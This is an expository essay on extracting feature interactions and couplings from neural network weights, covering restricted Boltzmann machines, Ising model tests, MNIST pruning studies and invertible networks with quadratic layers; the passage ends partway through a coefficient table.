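# Reading feature interactions from the weights of trained neural networks

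## What a feature interaction is, and what reading it from weights involves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are adjusted during training until the function fits some data. The function's inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the entries in a patient's record, are called features. Some features act on the result separately, so their effects add up, while others act jointly. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a review of the subject, uses "interaction" for cases where one feature's effect on the result depends on the value of another. Two medicines that are each safe alone but dangerous together interact in this sense.

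Training changes only a network's weights, so anything the network has learned about joint effects must be stored in them. These effects are hard to read directly because each interaction usually involves many weights, which usually take part in many other interactions too. A small family of methods converts the weights into explicit interaction terms, exactly for a few kinds of network and approximately for others. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, have in mind doctors who would like to compare the interactions in a risk model with those already known in medicine. A more ambitious use of the same idea, in physics, is to recover the forces between the parts of a system from a network trained only on measurements of that system.

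A feedforward network is a stack of layers, each made up of units. A unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. If the activation functions did nothing, the network would reduce to a weighted sum of its inputs, which contains no interactions, so every interaction in a plain feedforward network comes from an activation function.

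### The definition, and the coefficient

Tsang and colleagues use an established statistical definition. A set of features interacts in a function f if f cannot be written as a sum of functions that each ignore at least one feature in the set. For two features, this means that f(x₁, x₂) cannot be written as g(x₁) + h(x₂). For three, it means that f(x₁, x₂, x₃) cannot be written as g(x₁, x₂) + h(x₁, x₃) + k(x₂, x₃). The order of an interaction is the number of features in the set, and the effect of a feature on its own is called a main effect.

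Tsang and colleagues give the example x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which contains a pairwise interaction between features 1 and 2 and a three-way interaction among features 2, 3 and 4. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as an example of an interaction without multiplication. The features interact because of the ReLU's kink at zero. Raising x₁ changes the output only if the resulting sum is above zero, which depends on x₂.

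This definition answers yes or no. To get a size, one writes the function as a polynomial:

f(x) = a + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

The interaction coefficient of a set of different features is the number in front of their product. If each feature is either 0 or 1, every function has exactly one such polynomial, and it is finite. Powers such as x₁² never appear, because they equal x₁. With continuous features, powers do appear, and a function with a kink, such as ReLU, has no finite polynomial, which causes much of the difficulty with ordinary networks.

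The definition and the coefficient can also disagree. In f = x₁x₂x₃, features 1 and 2 interact by the definition, because the effect of x₁ depends on x₂ whenever x₃ isn't zero. In general, an interaction of order d can exist only if all the lower-order interactions among its features exist too. But the coefficient of x₁x₂ in f is zero, because it measures only the pair's interaction when every other feature is zero. So a pair that a method reports as having "no interaction" may still interact when other features are nonzero.

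### Interactions in an output and interactions in a probability

In a classifier, f is a score, such as the network's score for the digit seven. A generative model instead assigns a probability to each configuration of the features, and one can draw new examples from it. It singles out no feature as the outcome, and the function to expand is the logarithm of the probability. The probabilities of independent features multiply, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. A log-probability without interactions therefore describes independent features, and any departure from independence must appear as an interaction.

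Merger, René and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interacting Theories from Data*, call this log-probability the action, as physicists do. In models of discrete variables, an interaction coefficient in the log-probability is usually called a coupling.

Beentjes and Khamseh (2020), in *Higher-order interactions in statistical physics and machine learning*, define interaction in both settings for on/off variables and show that a logarithm converts one definition into the other. Their pair interaction is the change in log-probability when variable 1 switches on while variable 2 is on, minus the same change while variable 2 is off, with all other variables held at zero. A third-order interaction is the change in a pair interaction when a third variable switches on. Higher orders follow the same pattern, so an interaction of order n has 2ⁿ terms of alternating sign.

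For example, Haslbeck, Epskamp and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting the Ising Model*, consider two binary variables that are both off 14% of the time, both on 50% of the time, and in each of the two mixed states 18% of the time. The coupling is ln(0.50 × 0.14 / 0.18²), or about 0.77.

Output interactions and couplings can each occur without the other. If a network computes x₁x₂ from two independent coin flips, its output contains an interaction, but the log-probability of the coins contains none. If it computes x₁ + x₂ from two coins that tend to land the same way, the data contain a coupling but the output has no interaction. A list of interaction terms therefore means little unless we know which function the terms belong to.

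### Why not just measure correlations?

Correlations are cheap to compute, and it is tempting to treat them as a rough version of the same information. They aren't. Take three Gaussian variables with mean zero, whose inverse covariance matrix has the rows (1, −0.4, 0), (−0.4, 1, −0.4) and (0, −0.4, 1). For Gaussian variables the log-probability follows directly from this matrix. Up to a constant, it is

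−½(x₁² + x₂² + x₃²) + 0.4x₁x₂ + 0.4x₂x₃.

There is no x₁x₃ term, so variables 1 and 3 do not interact, but they are still correlated. Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 0.84/0.68 for each and a covariance of 0.16/0.68 between them, so their correlation is 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19. This correlation comes entirely from variable 2, which interacts with both.

Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, work through a similar trio in which the correlation reaches one third. They also state the general rule that a zero in the inverse covariance matrix of Gaussian variables means the two corresponding variables are independent once all the others are known.

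The difference has had practical consequences in biology. Amino acids that touch in a folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so researchers tried to predict contacts from correlations across related species. Nguyen, Zecchina and Berg (2017), in *Inverse statistical problems*, explain that this worked badly because correlations are transitive, so the two ends of a chain of real contacts can look connected even when they don't touch. In one bacterial protein they show, about half of the 20 most correlated pairs of positions were far apart. Ranking the pairs by fitted couplings instead produced considerably fewer false contacts.

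Variables can also interact without any pairwise correlation. If three variables take values −1 and +1, and their joint log-probability is Js₁s₂s₃ plus a constant, then every pair is uncorrelated however large J is, because summing over the third variable leaves the joint distribution of the other two uniform.

Inverting the covariance matrix to find couplings is a method for Gaussian variables. *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models* (2012) gives examples with discrete variables where the inverse has nonzero entries for pairs that don't interact directly. Couplings also depend on which variables are in the model, so a coupling is a direct connection only relative to those variables. Waldorp and Marsman take three variables whose only link is a shared hidden cause, and show that every pair has a nonzero coupling when the model leaves that cause out. Nguyen and colleagues raise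 the same worry about recordings of nerve cells, where an unrecorded cell can produce couplings between recorded ones.

### The same model, different coefficients

Coefficients also depend on how one codes the features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ take the values 0 and 1, and let s = 2x − 1, so that the same two states become −1 and +1. Then

x₁x₂ = (1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₁s₂)/4.

A pure pair term in the 0/1 coding becomes a pair term a quarter the size in the ±1 coding, plus two single-variable terms. In the two-variable example from Haslbeck and colleagues, the coupling of 0.770 under the 0/1 coding becomes 0.193 under the ±1 coding, and each single-variable coefficient goes from 0.251 to 0.318. The probabilities are identical under both codings, but the 0/1 coupling compares "both on" with the other three states, while the ±1 coupling compares states where the variables match with states where they differ.

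Haslbeck and colleagues note that the two models are statistically equivalent, so we can't use data to choose between the codings. They suggest using 0/1 when one state is the absence of something, such as a symptom, and ±1 when the states are opposites, such as supporting and opposing a policy.

Recoding inputs from 0/1 (x) to ±1 (s) is mostly harmless if a model has only pair terms, since all couplings shrink by the same factor of four and keep their ranking. It matters more when the model has higher-order terms. The product x₁x₂x₃ becomes one eighth of a sum that includes s₁s₂, s₁s₃ and s₂s₃, so a model with one triple term and no pair terms gains three pair terms from recoding alone. Subtracting the average brightness from every pixel similarly changes the lower-order terms of a polynomial in continuous features. Neither change affects whether a highest-order term is present, but lower-order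 coefficients can be compared between two models only when both use the same coding.

### Why the raw weights are not the answer

It would be convenient if a large weight meant a strong interaction. A toy network shows how far this is from true. It has two inputs and two hidden units, and its activation function squares its argument. Give the first unit the incoming weights (1, 1) and the second (1, −1), and let the output be a quarter of the first minus a quarter of the second:

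¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)² = x₁x₂.

The network computes a pure interaction with coefficient 1. Flipping the sign of the last weight changes the output to ½x₁² + ½x₂², which has no interaction, even though every weight keeps the same magnitude. Each hidden unit still mixes the two inputs, but the units' contributions to the interaction cancel.

Different weights can also compute exactly the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ways this happens. One can reorder the units of a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights. With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, one can flip the signs of all of these. Reordering alone gives a layer of n units n! equivalent versions, or 3,628,800 for ten units, and the counts for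 successive layers multiply (*Interfaces and Modules*, 2026).

Merger and colleagues drew data from a network with random weights and trained a second network of the same design on that data. With enough data, the two networks' interaction coefficients agreed, but their weights did not.

So the useful quantity is some combination of weights that these rearrangements leave alone. For a network with one hidden layer of squaring units and no biases, that combination is easy to find. Write wⱼ₁ and wⱼ₂ for the weights from inputs 1 and 2 into hidden unit j, and aⱼ for the weight from unit j to the output. Expanding the squares gives the coefficient of x₁x₂ as

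2 Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ₁wⱼ₂.

In the toy network, the two units contribute ½ each, which sum to 1. After the sign flip, they contribute ½ and −½, which sum to 0. Reordering the units doesn't change the sum. Because each unit squares its input, doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weight by four leaves its contribution unchanged. The calculation is a closed form, meaning a finite formula that gives the interaction coefficients from the weights without using data.

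### Querying the model instead

Another approach ignores the weights and uses only the number the network returns for each input. A test for a pair of features evaluates the network at all four combinations of low and high values, then checks whether the effect of changing both features equals the sum of the effects of changing each alone. *How does this interaction affect me?* uses a test of this kind. Work that studies generative models through their outputs also takes this approach. *Autonomous Emergence of Hamiltonian in Deep Generative Models* (2026), for instance, examines a frozen diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into data step by step) through its score field, the direction in which the log-probability rises fastest at each point, and compares the result with the forces in a known physical system.

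Queries work on any architecture. Their first weakness is that they test the function only at the chosen inputs. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂), corners at −1 and +1 give 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2, so the test detects an interaction. Corners at 0 and 1 give 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the test misses it.

The second weakness is the number of candidates. A 28 by 28 pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits often used for testing, has 784 features, which make 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples. A modern computer could evaluate a small network that many times for one choice of corners. But there are about 15.6 billion sets of four, and the evaluations must be repeated for every new choice of corners. Estimating each candidate from data is worse, because a statistical test with a 1% false positive rate would produce around 800,000 false triples. Tsang and colleagues cite both the exponential growth and the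 false discoveries as reasons not to test combinations one at a time.

Reading interactions "from the weights" means deriving the terms from the parameters, without searching through inputs. How precisely this can be done depends on the activation function. Merger and colleagues chose a quadratic one for their invertible networks so that the log-probability would be a polynomial with computable coefficients, while Tsang and colleagues, working with ReLU, only rank likely interactions by the size of the weights along their paths. Even with an exact formula, listing the coefficients of 80 million triples takes 80 million numbers. But any one of them can be computed when needed, and the weights store the whole list much more compactly.

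## Restricted Boltzmann machines: couplings from summing out hidden units

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a generative network with two groups of on/off units. The visible units hold the features, such as the black and white pixels of an image, and the hidden units correspond to nothing in the data. Each weight joins a visible unit to a hidden one, and the network is called "restricted" because no weights join units within the same group. Features can therefore be coupled only through the hidden units, and we can calculate these couplings exactly.

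Write vⱼ for the visible units and hᵢ for the hidden units, all equal to 0 or 1. Let wᵢⱼ be the weight between hidden unit i and visible unit j, and let bⱼ and cᵢ be the biases. The machine gives each joint configuration a probability proportional to

exp(Σ bⱼvⱼ + Σ cᵢhᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼhᵢvⱼ).

The data show only the visible units, so the probability of v is a sum over every possible state of the hidden units. With 400 hidden units there are 2⁴⁰⁰ such states. But the hidden units don't interact with each other, so the sum splits into a product with one factor per hidden unit. Each factor has just two terms, 1 for the unit being off and exp(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ) for it being on. Taking the logarithm gives

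ln p(v) = constant + Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ + Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ)).

The visible biases affect only single features, so all the couplings come from the last sum. The function ln(1 + eˣ) is a smoothed ReLU, nearly flat for very negative x and nearly a straight line for large positive x. The bend between these two regions generally produces couplings of every order.

In an ordinary Boltzmann machine without hidden units, the parameters are the couplings between features, and training fits them to the observed correlations. *Statistical Physics and Representations in Real and Artificial Neural Networks* (2017) contrasts this with the restricted machine, where features are correlated because they share an input. A single table of weights between the features and the hidden units determines the couplings of every order.

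### The coupling between two features

Take a single hidden unit with bias c, joined to two features by weights w₁ and w₂. Its contribution to the log-probability has four possible values. With c = 0 and w₁ = w₂ = 2, they are:

| v₁ | v₂ | Contribution | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ln(1 + e^c) | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0 | ln(1 + e^(c+w₁)) | 2.127 |
| 0 | 1 | ln(1 + e^(c+w₂)) | 2.127 |
| 1 | 1 | ln(1 + e^(c+w₁+w₂)) | 4.018 |

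We want a polynomial a + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₁₂v₁v₂ that matches all four rows. The top row gives a, and the next two rows give a₁ and a₂ after subtracting a. Whatever remains in the bottom row is the coupling:

a₁₂ = ln[ (1 + e^(c+w₁+w₂))(1 + e^c) / ((1 + e^(c+w₁))(1 + e^(c+w₂))) ].

The coupling here is 4.018 − 2.127 − 2.127 + 0.693, or about 0.457. Since e^0.457 is 1.58, having both features on is 1.58 times as probable as it would be if their separate effects multiplied.

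The hidden bias c matters as much as the weights. With the same weights, the coupling is 0.868 at c = −2, where the two inputs together switch the unit from probably off to probably on. At c = −10 it is about 0.002, because the unit almost certainly stays off whatever the features' values. The coupling is always positive when the two weights have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. In a machine with many hidden units, the contributions from each unit add up, so they can cancel.

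Cossu, Del Debbio and colleagues (2018), in *Machine learning determination of dynamical parameters*, derived this formula by expanding each hidden unit's contribution as a power series. With 0/1 variables, a term such as v₁³v₂ equals v₁v₂ and so counts towards the pair coupling. They therefore had to collect contributions from every power and sum the infinite series back into a logarithm.

Beentjes and Khamseh reached the same result in a few lines from their definition of a coupling. Dividing the four probabilities in that definition cancels the normalising constant and the visible biases, leaving exactly the fraction above. This derivation also does not need the power series, which at c = 0 converges only for inputs smaller than π. The input in the example reaches 4, where the series diverges but the formula is still correct.

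### Higher orders and their cost

If a third feature is connected to the same hidden unit, also with weight 2, the coupling between the first two is still 0.457 when the third is off. When the third is on, the same calculation gives 0.093. The third-order coupling is the change between these values, −0.364. It is negative because the hidden unit saturates. Any two of the features already turn the unit on with a probability of 98%, so a third can add little.

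For a set K of n features, the pattern is an alternating sum over all the subsets S of K:

coupling(K) = Σᵢ Σ_S (−1)^(n−|S|) ln(1 + exp(cᵢ + Σ_{j in S} wᵢⱼ)).

Computing the coupling among n features requires 2ⁿ logarithms per hidden unit, so only low-order couplings can be computed quickly. In a machine with 400 hidden units, a pair of features requires 1,600 logarithms, a set of ten about 410,000, and a set of thirty about 430 billion.

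Bulso and Roudi (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines as Models of Interacting Variables*, extended the formula to hidden units that take values other than 0 and 1. Using a 1939 theorem by Marcinkiewicz, they showed that a type of hidden unit produces either pair couplings only or, for general weights, couplings of every order, so no type produces only pairs and triples, for example, whatever the weights are. Removing weights can still cap the order, because features can share a coupling only if at least one hidden unit connects to all of them.

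Summing out Gaussian hidden units leaves couplings only between pairs of features. If the hidden units have variance one, the coupling between features 1 and 2 is Σᵢ wᵢ₁wᵢ₂. In *Selection of sequence motifs and generative Hopfield-Potts models for protein families* (2019), the visible units are positions in a protein, and the hidden units are Gaussian so that the learned patterns can be read as couplings between pairs of amino acids.

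Bulso and Roudi also studied hidden units whose typical response grows exponentially with their input. For these, the coupling of order n is

Σᵢ λᵢ(e^(wᵢ₁) − 1)(e^(wᵢ₂) − 1)…(e^(wᵢₙ) − 1),

where λᵢ depends only on the unit's bias. This takes n factors per hidden unit instead of 2ⁿ logarithms, so the high cost belongs to the on/off units and not to the method. To check the mapping, they built a machine with three visible and four hidden units of this type whose only coupling was a triple. They then drew samples from it, and the eight possible configurations appeared as often as the formula predicted.

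### Tests on the Ising model

The formula gives a machine's couplings exactly, but the machine may not have learned the right ones. Cossu and colleagues tested this by training machines on the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism whose couplings are known. The model is a grid of spins, each −1 or +1, that tend to match their neighbours. Its log-probability contains the product of each neighbouring pair of spins, divided by the temperature T, and no other interactions.

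They used an 8 by 8 grid whose edges wrap around, so 128 of its 2,016 pairs of sites are neighbours. At each of 13 temperatures from 1.8 to 3.0, they simulated 100,000 configurations and trained a machine with 64 hidden units on them. This range includes the critical temperature, around 2.27, where a large grid changes from mostly aligned to disordered. They then converted each extracted coupling from the 0/1 coding to the ±1 coding and halved it, because their formula counts each pair twice. The correct value at temperature T was therefore 1/(2T) for neighbours and zero for all other pairs.

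The extracted couplings fell into two groups, one around zero and one near the correct value for neighbours. At every temperature, the average over neighbouring pairs agreed with 1/(2T) to within the spread between pairs. Because these pairs all have the same true coupling, the average hides errors in individual couplings. Third- and fourth-order couplings mostly clustered around zero, their correct value. At some of the higher temperatures, a second cluster of third-order couplings appeared, which Cossu and colleagues could not explain.

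The errors grew when training was incomplete or the machine was too small. Partway through training at T = 2.2, the machine showed couplings between distant spins, which later faded. On a 16 by 16 grid at T = 1.8, a machine with 256 hidden units gave 0.258 ± 0.017 for the neighbour coupling, against an expected 0.277, and was still improving when training stopped. With only 144 hidden units, a group of false couplings remained at around 0.15, more than half the size of the real ones. With real data, the true couplings would be unknown, so false ones could not be identified by comparison.

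Part of the trouble is that training is approximate. The exact weight update depends on an average over all configurations, which takes too long to compute. Contrastive divergence, the usual shortcut, starts from training examples and resamples the hidden and visible units in turn for a few rounds. Cossu and colleagues found that the two simplest measures of progress, the loss and the reconstruction error, were not enough to judge training. In one run the likelihood of the data rose or fell depending on the number of rounds, while the loss looked the same throughout. They recommend also comparing the averages and fluctuations of generated samples with those of the data.

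The machine is particularly inaccurate on rare configurations because they have little effect on training, yet the coupling formula gives them the same weight as common ones. For a chain of six spins, Cossu and colleagues compared the machine's probabilities with the true ones on all 64 configurations. After 4,000 passes through the data, the overall distribution looked very close, but the error in the log-probability still had a standard deviation of 0.55, a factor of about 1.7 in probability.

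### Is the network needed?

One can also estimate the four probabilities in a coupling by counting samples, without a network. Beentjes and Khamseh did this on the same 8 by 8 grids. Counting has no built-in bias, but it can use only samples in which all the other spins are "off", and these are rare at high temperatures. With 100,000 samples, the estimates were stable up to about T = 2.6. At T = 3.0, counting needed 8 million samples, while a number comparable to 100,000 was enough for the machine.

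Counting was more accurate than the restricted Boltzmann machine and took less computing time once Beentjes and Khamseh used the knowledge of which spins are neighbours. They then had to fix only the spins next to the pair being estimated. At T = 2.2, 10,000 samples were enough to estimate the interaction for every neighbouring pair this way, whereas a restricted Boltzmann machine doesn't train well on so few. So the machine is most useful when the structure is unknown and the dataset is large but not enormous.

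A restricted Boltzmann machine with on/off hidden units also has an advantage over models that allow only pair couplings, because it can represent triple couplings. Suppose the true distribution has a triple coupling J₁₂₃ but no coupling between features 1 and 2 alone. Beentjes and Khamseh point out that a pairs-only fit will produce a false coupling between features 1 and 2, equal to J₁₂₃ times the average of v₃.

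### Which orders matter for handwritten digits

Bulso and Roudi trained machines with 50 to 1,200 hidden units on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, after turning each of the 784 pixels black or white. They compared four types of hidden unit and extracted couplings up to third order.

The typical size of a coupling fell steeply with its order, by a factor of about 30 per step in most of the machines. This happens because, when the weights are small, an order-n coupling is roughly a sum of products of n weights, so each additional feature multiplies every product by another small weight. The approximation fails for large weights. In the worked example above, it gives 1.0, while the exact value is 0.457. With weights of 0.2, it gives 0.0100, while the exact value is 0.0099. On MNIST, it was accurate for pairs except in the machines with 50 or 100 hidden units, which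 had larger weights.

Bulso and Roudi conclude that the trained machines are essentially low-order models. I would read this as a statement about individual couplings rather than their combined effect, because triples far outnumber pairs. An image with 100 white pixels activates 4,950 pair couplings and 161,700 triple couplings, about 33 times as many. Even if each triple coupling were 30 times weaker than a pair coupling, the triples could still matter if their signs agreed.

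The machines' fit to the digits is better evidence on this point. Up to about 400 hidden units, the pairs-only machine assigned the highest probability to test images, so pairs capture much of the structure. But it stopped improving at around 100 hidden units, and the machine with exponential units overtook it beyond 400, so higher-order interactions seem to carry some real information.

Reading off that information is harder. For large enough machines, the different nonlinear hidden units gave similar pair couplings up to an overall scale, but their triple couplings did not agree. Errors compound as more weights are multiplied together. Bulso and Roudi estimate that if each weight is uncertain by 10%, couplings beyond about the seventh order are meaningless.

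### Averaging over the other features

The formula so far holds every other feature at zero. For digits, this means evaluating the probability of an image that is black except for two white pixels, and no training image looks like that. *Inferring effective couplings with restricted Boltzmann machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner, Navas Gómez and Seoane, 2024) derives a formula that averages over the other features instead. *Diluting Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Díaz-Faloh and Mulet, 2025) restates this formula and uses it to compare pruned machines.

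The average comes from the ±1 coding, where a pair coefficient is a quarter of the four-way comparison averaged over all settings of the remaining features. In the example with three features, the comparison gives 0.457 with the third feature off and 0.093 with it on, which average to 0.275, so the ±1 coupling is 0.069. Dividing the all-off value by four, as in the Ising tests, would give 0.114. The two methods agree when there are no higher-order couplings, so the Ising model, which has none, is poorly suited to distinguishing them.

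With 784 pixels, nobody can average over 2⁷⁸² settings. But the other features affect a hidden unit only through their total input, X. Since X is a sum of many independent contributions, it is approximately Gaussian. Let uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ/4 and ζᵢ = ½(cᵢ + ½Σⱼwᵢⱼ). The coupling is then

J₁₂ = ¼ Σᵢ ⟨ ln[ cosh(ζᵢ+uᵢ₁+uᵢ₂+X) cosh(ζᵢ−uᵢ₁−uᵢ₂+X) / (cosh(ζᵢ+uᵢ₁−uᵢ₂+X) cosh(ζᵢ−uᵢ₁+uᵢ₂+X)) ] ⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over a Gaussian X with mean zero and a variance equal to the sum of uᵢₖ² over the other features. This replaces an astronomical sum with one ordinary integral per hidden unit. The approximation should be worst for a hidden unit with only a few strong weights, because X is then far from Gaussian.

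According to Díaz-Faloh and Mulet, Decelle and colleagues showed that this mapping captures a machine's effective interactions better than earlier mappings. But it still has the problem of unfamiliar configurations, because it gives equal weight to every setting of the other pixels, and nearly all of those settings look like static.

### Comparing pruned machines

Díaz-Faloh and Mulet tested whether a machine recovers after losing many of its weights. They trained machines with 400 hidden units on MNIST, removed the smallest remaining weights, and retrained the machines. Retraining restored most of the quality of the generated digits, but the retrained machines broke down sooner under further pruning than machines trained from scratch with the same number of weights.

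To see why, Díaz-Faloh and Mulet looked for differences inside the machines with principal component analysis, which projects many numbers onto the few directions in which they vary most. The raw weights of the retrained machines formed a separate group from those of the machines trained from scratch. This separation reflected only which weights were missing, because it vanished when they removed the same weights from the from-scratch machines before training.

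Díaz-Faloh and Mulet repeated the comparison with the extracted pair couplings, which don't depend on the order of the hidden units. This time a weaker separation remained even when the same weights were missing. Retrained machines also stayed close to pruned machines that had not been retrained. They conclude that retraining does not erase the effects of the first round of training.

The couplings clearly captured something that the raw weights did not. It is less certain what that was, because the pruning always removed the weakest weights of an already trained machine, and Díaz-Faloh and Mulet suggest that this shared treatment explains the grouping. The comparison also omits all couplings above second order.

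### Why one hidden layer matters

All of these formulas assume that the hidden units don't interact with each other. If we add a second hidden layer on top of the first, we can sum it out as before, but this creates couplings of every order between the units of the first layer. The sum over the first layer then no longer splits into separate factors, and with 400 units it has 2⁴⁰⁰ terms. Weights between hidden units of the same layer cause the same problem. Bulso and Roudi's most general expression remains valid in both cases, but every term in it contains a sum of this size, so in general it is no longer a practical way to compute the couplings.

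## Invertible networks with quadratic layers: computing the interaction terms

Restricted Boltzmann machines are limited to one hidden layer because we have to sum out the hidden units. In an invertible network, each layer has as many units as the data have features and can be run backwards, so every data point x corresponds to exactly one output z. With nothing to sum out, we can stack many layers and still write down the probability of x directly. Merger and colleagues found a type of layer for which the logarithm of this probability, the action, is a polynomial whose coefficients follow from the weights. Their method is for continuous features, such as grey-scale pixels or the firing rates of nerve cells.

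### From Gaussian noise to the action

The outputs z are called latent variables. Training adjusts the weights until the latent variables computed from the data look like independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. Running the network backwards on Gaussian noise then produces new data. Since the noise contains no interactions, all the interactions in the generated data come from the network's map, f.

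The change-of-variables formula gives the probability density of a data point:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|.

Here p_Z is the density of the Gaussian noise, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around x. For one variable with z = 2x, the factor is 2, because the data are squeezed into half the width of the noise and must be twice as dense. With d features, taking the logarithm gives the action:

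S(x) = −½|f(x)|² + ln|det J(x)| − (d/2) ln 2π.

Training maximises the average of S over the data. Merger (2024), in her doctoral thesis *Interactions on structured networks*, explains why fitting the coefficients of a polynomial directly, without a network, is impractical. Each training step would need averages over the current distribution, which also makes restricted Boltzmann machines hard to train. An invertible network does not need these averages because its density is already normalised.

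The action is a polynomial only if f and ln|det J| are both polynomials. The second condition is stricter, because det J is a polynomial whenever f is, and the logarithm of a polynomial is a polynomial only if the original is constant.

### A quadratic step with determinant 1

A linear map Wx + b with an invertible matrix W meets both conditions, since its determinant is the same everywhere. But a network of linear maps can only turn Gaussian noise into other Gaussian distributions, which have no interactions above second order.

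Adding a square, as in z = x + 0.3x², gives a map that meets neither requirement. It has no inverse, because the inputs 0 and −3.33 both give z = 0, and its derivative is 1 + 0.6x, whose logarithm is not a polynomial.

Merger and colleagues get around this with a design that Dinh, Krueger and Bengio published in 2014. It splits the variables h into two halves, h₁ and h₂. The first half passes through unchanged, and the second half has a function of the first added to it:

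h₁ → h₁, h₂ → h₂ + q(h₁).

To invert the step, we compute q(h₁) from the unchanged half and subtract it from the second half, which works even though q has no inverse. Merger and colleagues choose q to be quadratic, so each variable in the second half receives a weighted sum of products of pairs of variables from the first half, with the weights learned in training.

The Jacobian of this step has ones on its diagonal, because each variable contributes to its own output with weight one. The derivatives of q all lie below the diagonal, because q depends only on h₁ and changes only h₂. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so here it is 1. The step preserves volume because it slides points along the h₂ directions by a distance that depends only on h₁, like pushing the cards of a deck sideways.

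The determinant is 1, so its logarithm adds nothing to the action. We get the action of the step's input from the action of its output by substituting h₂ + q(h₁) for the second half of the output. The action of the latent variables is a polynomial, −½|z|² plus a constant. Substituting one polynomial into another gives a polynomial, so the action stays polynomial at every layer as we work backwards from the latent variables.

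The full network alternates linear maps with quadratic steps, beginning and ending with a linear map. The linear maps between the quadratic steps mix the variables, so the first half contains different combinations at each step. Without them, the first half would pass through all the quadratic steps unchanged, and those steps would be equivalent to a single one.

Constant determinants also restrict what the network can learn. If f scales volume by the same factor everywhere, p(x) peaks only where the Gaussian density of f(x) peaks, so the learned distribution has exactly one peak.

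### A two-variable example

Take two features and a single quadratic step:

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂ + cx₁².

The Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (2cx₁, 1), and its determinant is 1 × 1 − 0 × 2cx₁ = 1. The action is therefore −½z₁² − ½z₂² − ln 2π. Substituting for z₁ and z₂ and expanding the square gives

S(x) = −½x₁² − ½x₂² − cx₁²x₂ − ½c²x₁⁴ − ln 2π.

With c = 0.3, the cubic coefficient is −0.3 and the quartic coefficient is −0.045.

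The cubic term means that large positive or negative values of x₁ go with low values of x₂. Running the network backwards generates x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ − 0.3z₁², so x₂ is centred on 0 when x₁ is 0 and on −1.2 when x₁ is 2 or −2. The two features are still uncorrelated, because the effect is the same on both sides of zero.

With continuous features, the degree of a term can exceed the number of features in it. The term x₁²x₂ has degree three but involves two features, and x₁⁴ involves only one. Merger and colleagues call a term a k-point interaction only if its k variables are all different, and call terms such as x₁⁴ self-interactions.

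A linear map is enough to turn the cubic term into a three-feature interaction. Suppose the network first mixes x₁ with a third feature, so that (x₁ + x₃)/√2 takes the place of x₁ in the quadratic step. Then −0.3x₁²x₂ becomes

−0.15x₁²x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂x₃ − 0.15x₃²x₂.

The middle term couples all three features. The quadratic step supplies the nonlinearity, and the linear map determines which features take part.

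### Updating the coefficients layer by layer

To apply this substitution to larger networks, we write it as a rule for coefficients. Let A⁽ᵏ⁾ be the table of degree-k coefficients for a step's output, and B⁽ᵏ⁾ the table for its input. We know the tables at the latent end, where A⁽²⁾ has −½ on its diagonal and the only other nonzero coefficient is the constant. We therefore calculate backwards through the network, from the last layer to the data.

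The tables are symmetric and list every ordering of a product separately. The coefficient −0.3 of x₁²x₂ appears as three entries of −0.1, for the orderings 112, 121 and 211. To get the coefficient of a product of three different features, we multiply its table entry by six.

**Linear step.** The output is Wx + b, and a term of degree m has m slots for variables. On substitution, each slot receives either a part of Wx, which still contains a variable, or a part of b, which is just a number. If k slots keep a variable, the degree drops from m to k. There are C(m, k) ways to choose those k slots, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of m. The new table is

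B⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σ C(m, k) A⁽ᵐ⁾ · b^(m−k) · W^k, summed over all m ≥ k,

where the dots mean filling m − k slots with b and k slots with W. The constant B⁽⁰⁾ also gains ln|det W|.

Applying this to the latent variables gives B⁽¹⁾ = −Wᵀb and B⁽²⁾ = −½WᵀW. Rotating the latent variables changes W but not WᵀW, which is one reason networks with different weights can have the same coefficients.

A linear step never raises the degree, but its biases move contributions down. If we shift x₁ by 0.5 in the example, the cubic term becomes

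−0.3(x₁ + 0.5)²x₂ = −0.3x₁²x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂ − 0.075x₂,

which contains an ordinary pair interaction that was not there before.

**Quadratic step.** The output is h + χ(h, h), where χ is the table of trained quadratic weights. Each slot now receives either a single variable or a product of two. If j slots receive a product, the degree rises by j. So a table of degree k collects contributions from tables of degree k − j:

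B⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σ C(k − j, j) A⁽ᵏ⁻ʲ⁾ · χ^j, summed over j from 0 to k/2,

followed by averaging over all orderings to make the table symmetric again. Up to degree four, this gives:

| Degree | New table |
|---|---|
| 0 | A⁽⁰⁾ |
| 1 | A⁽¹⁾ |
| 2 | A⁽²⁾ + A⁽¹⁾·χ |
| 3 | A⁽³⁾ + 2A⁽²⁾·χ |
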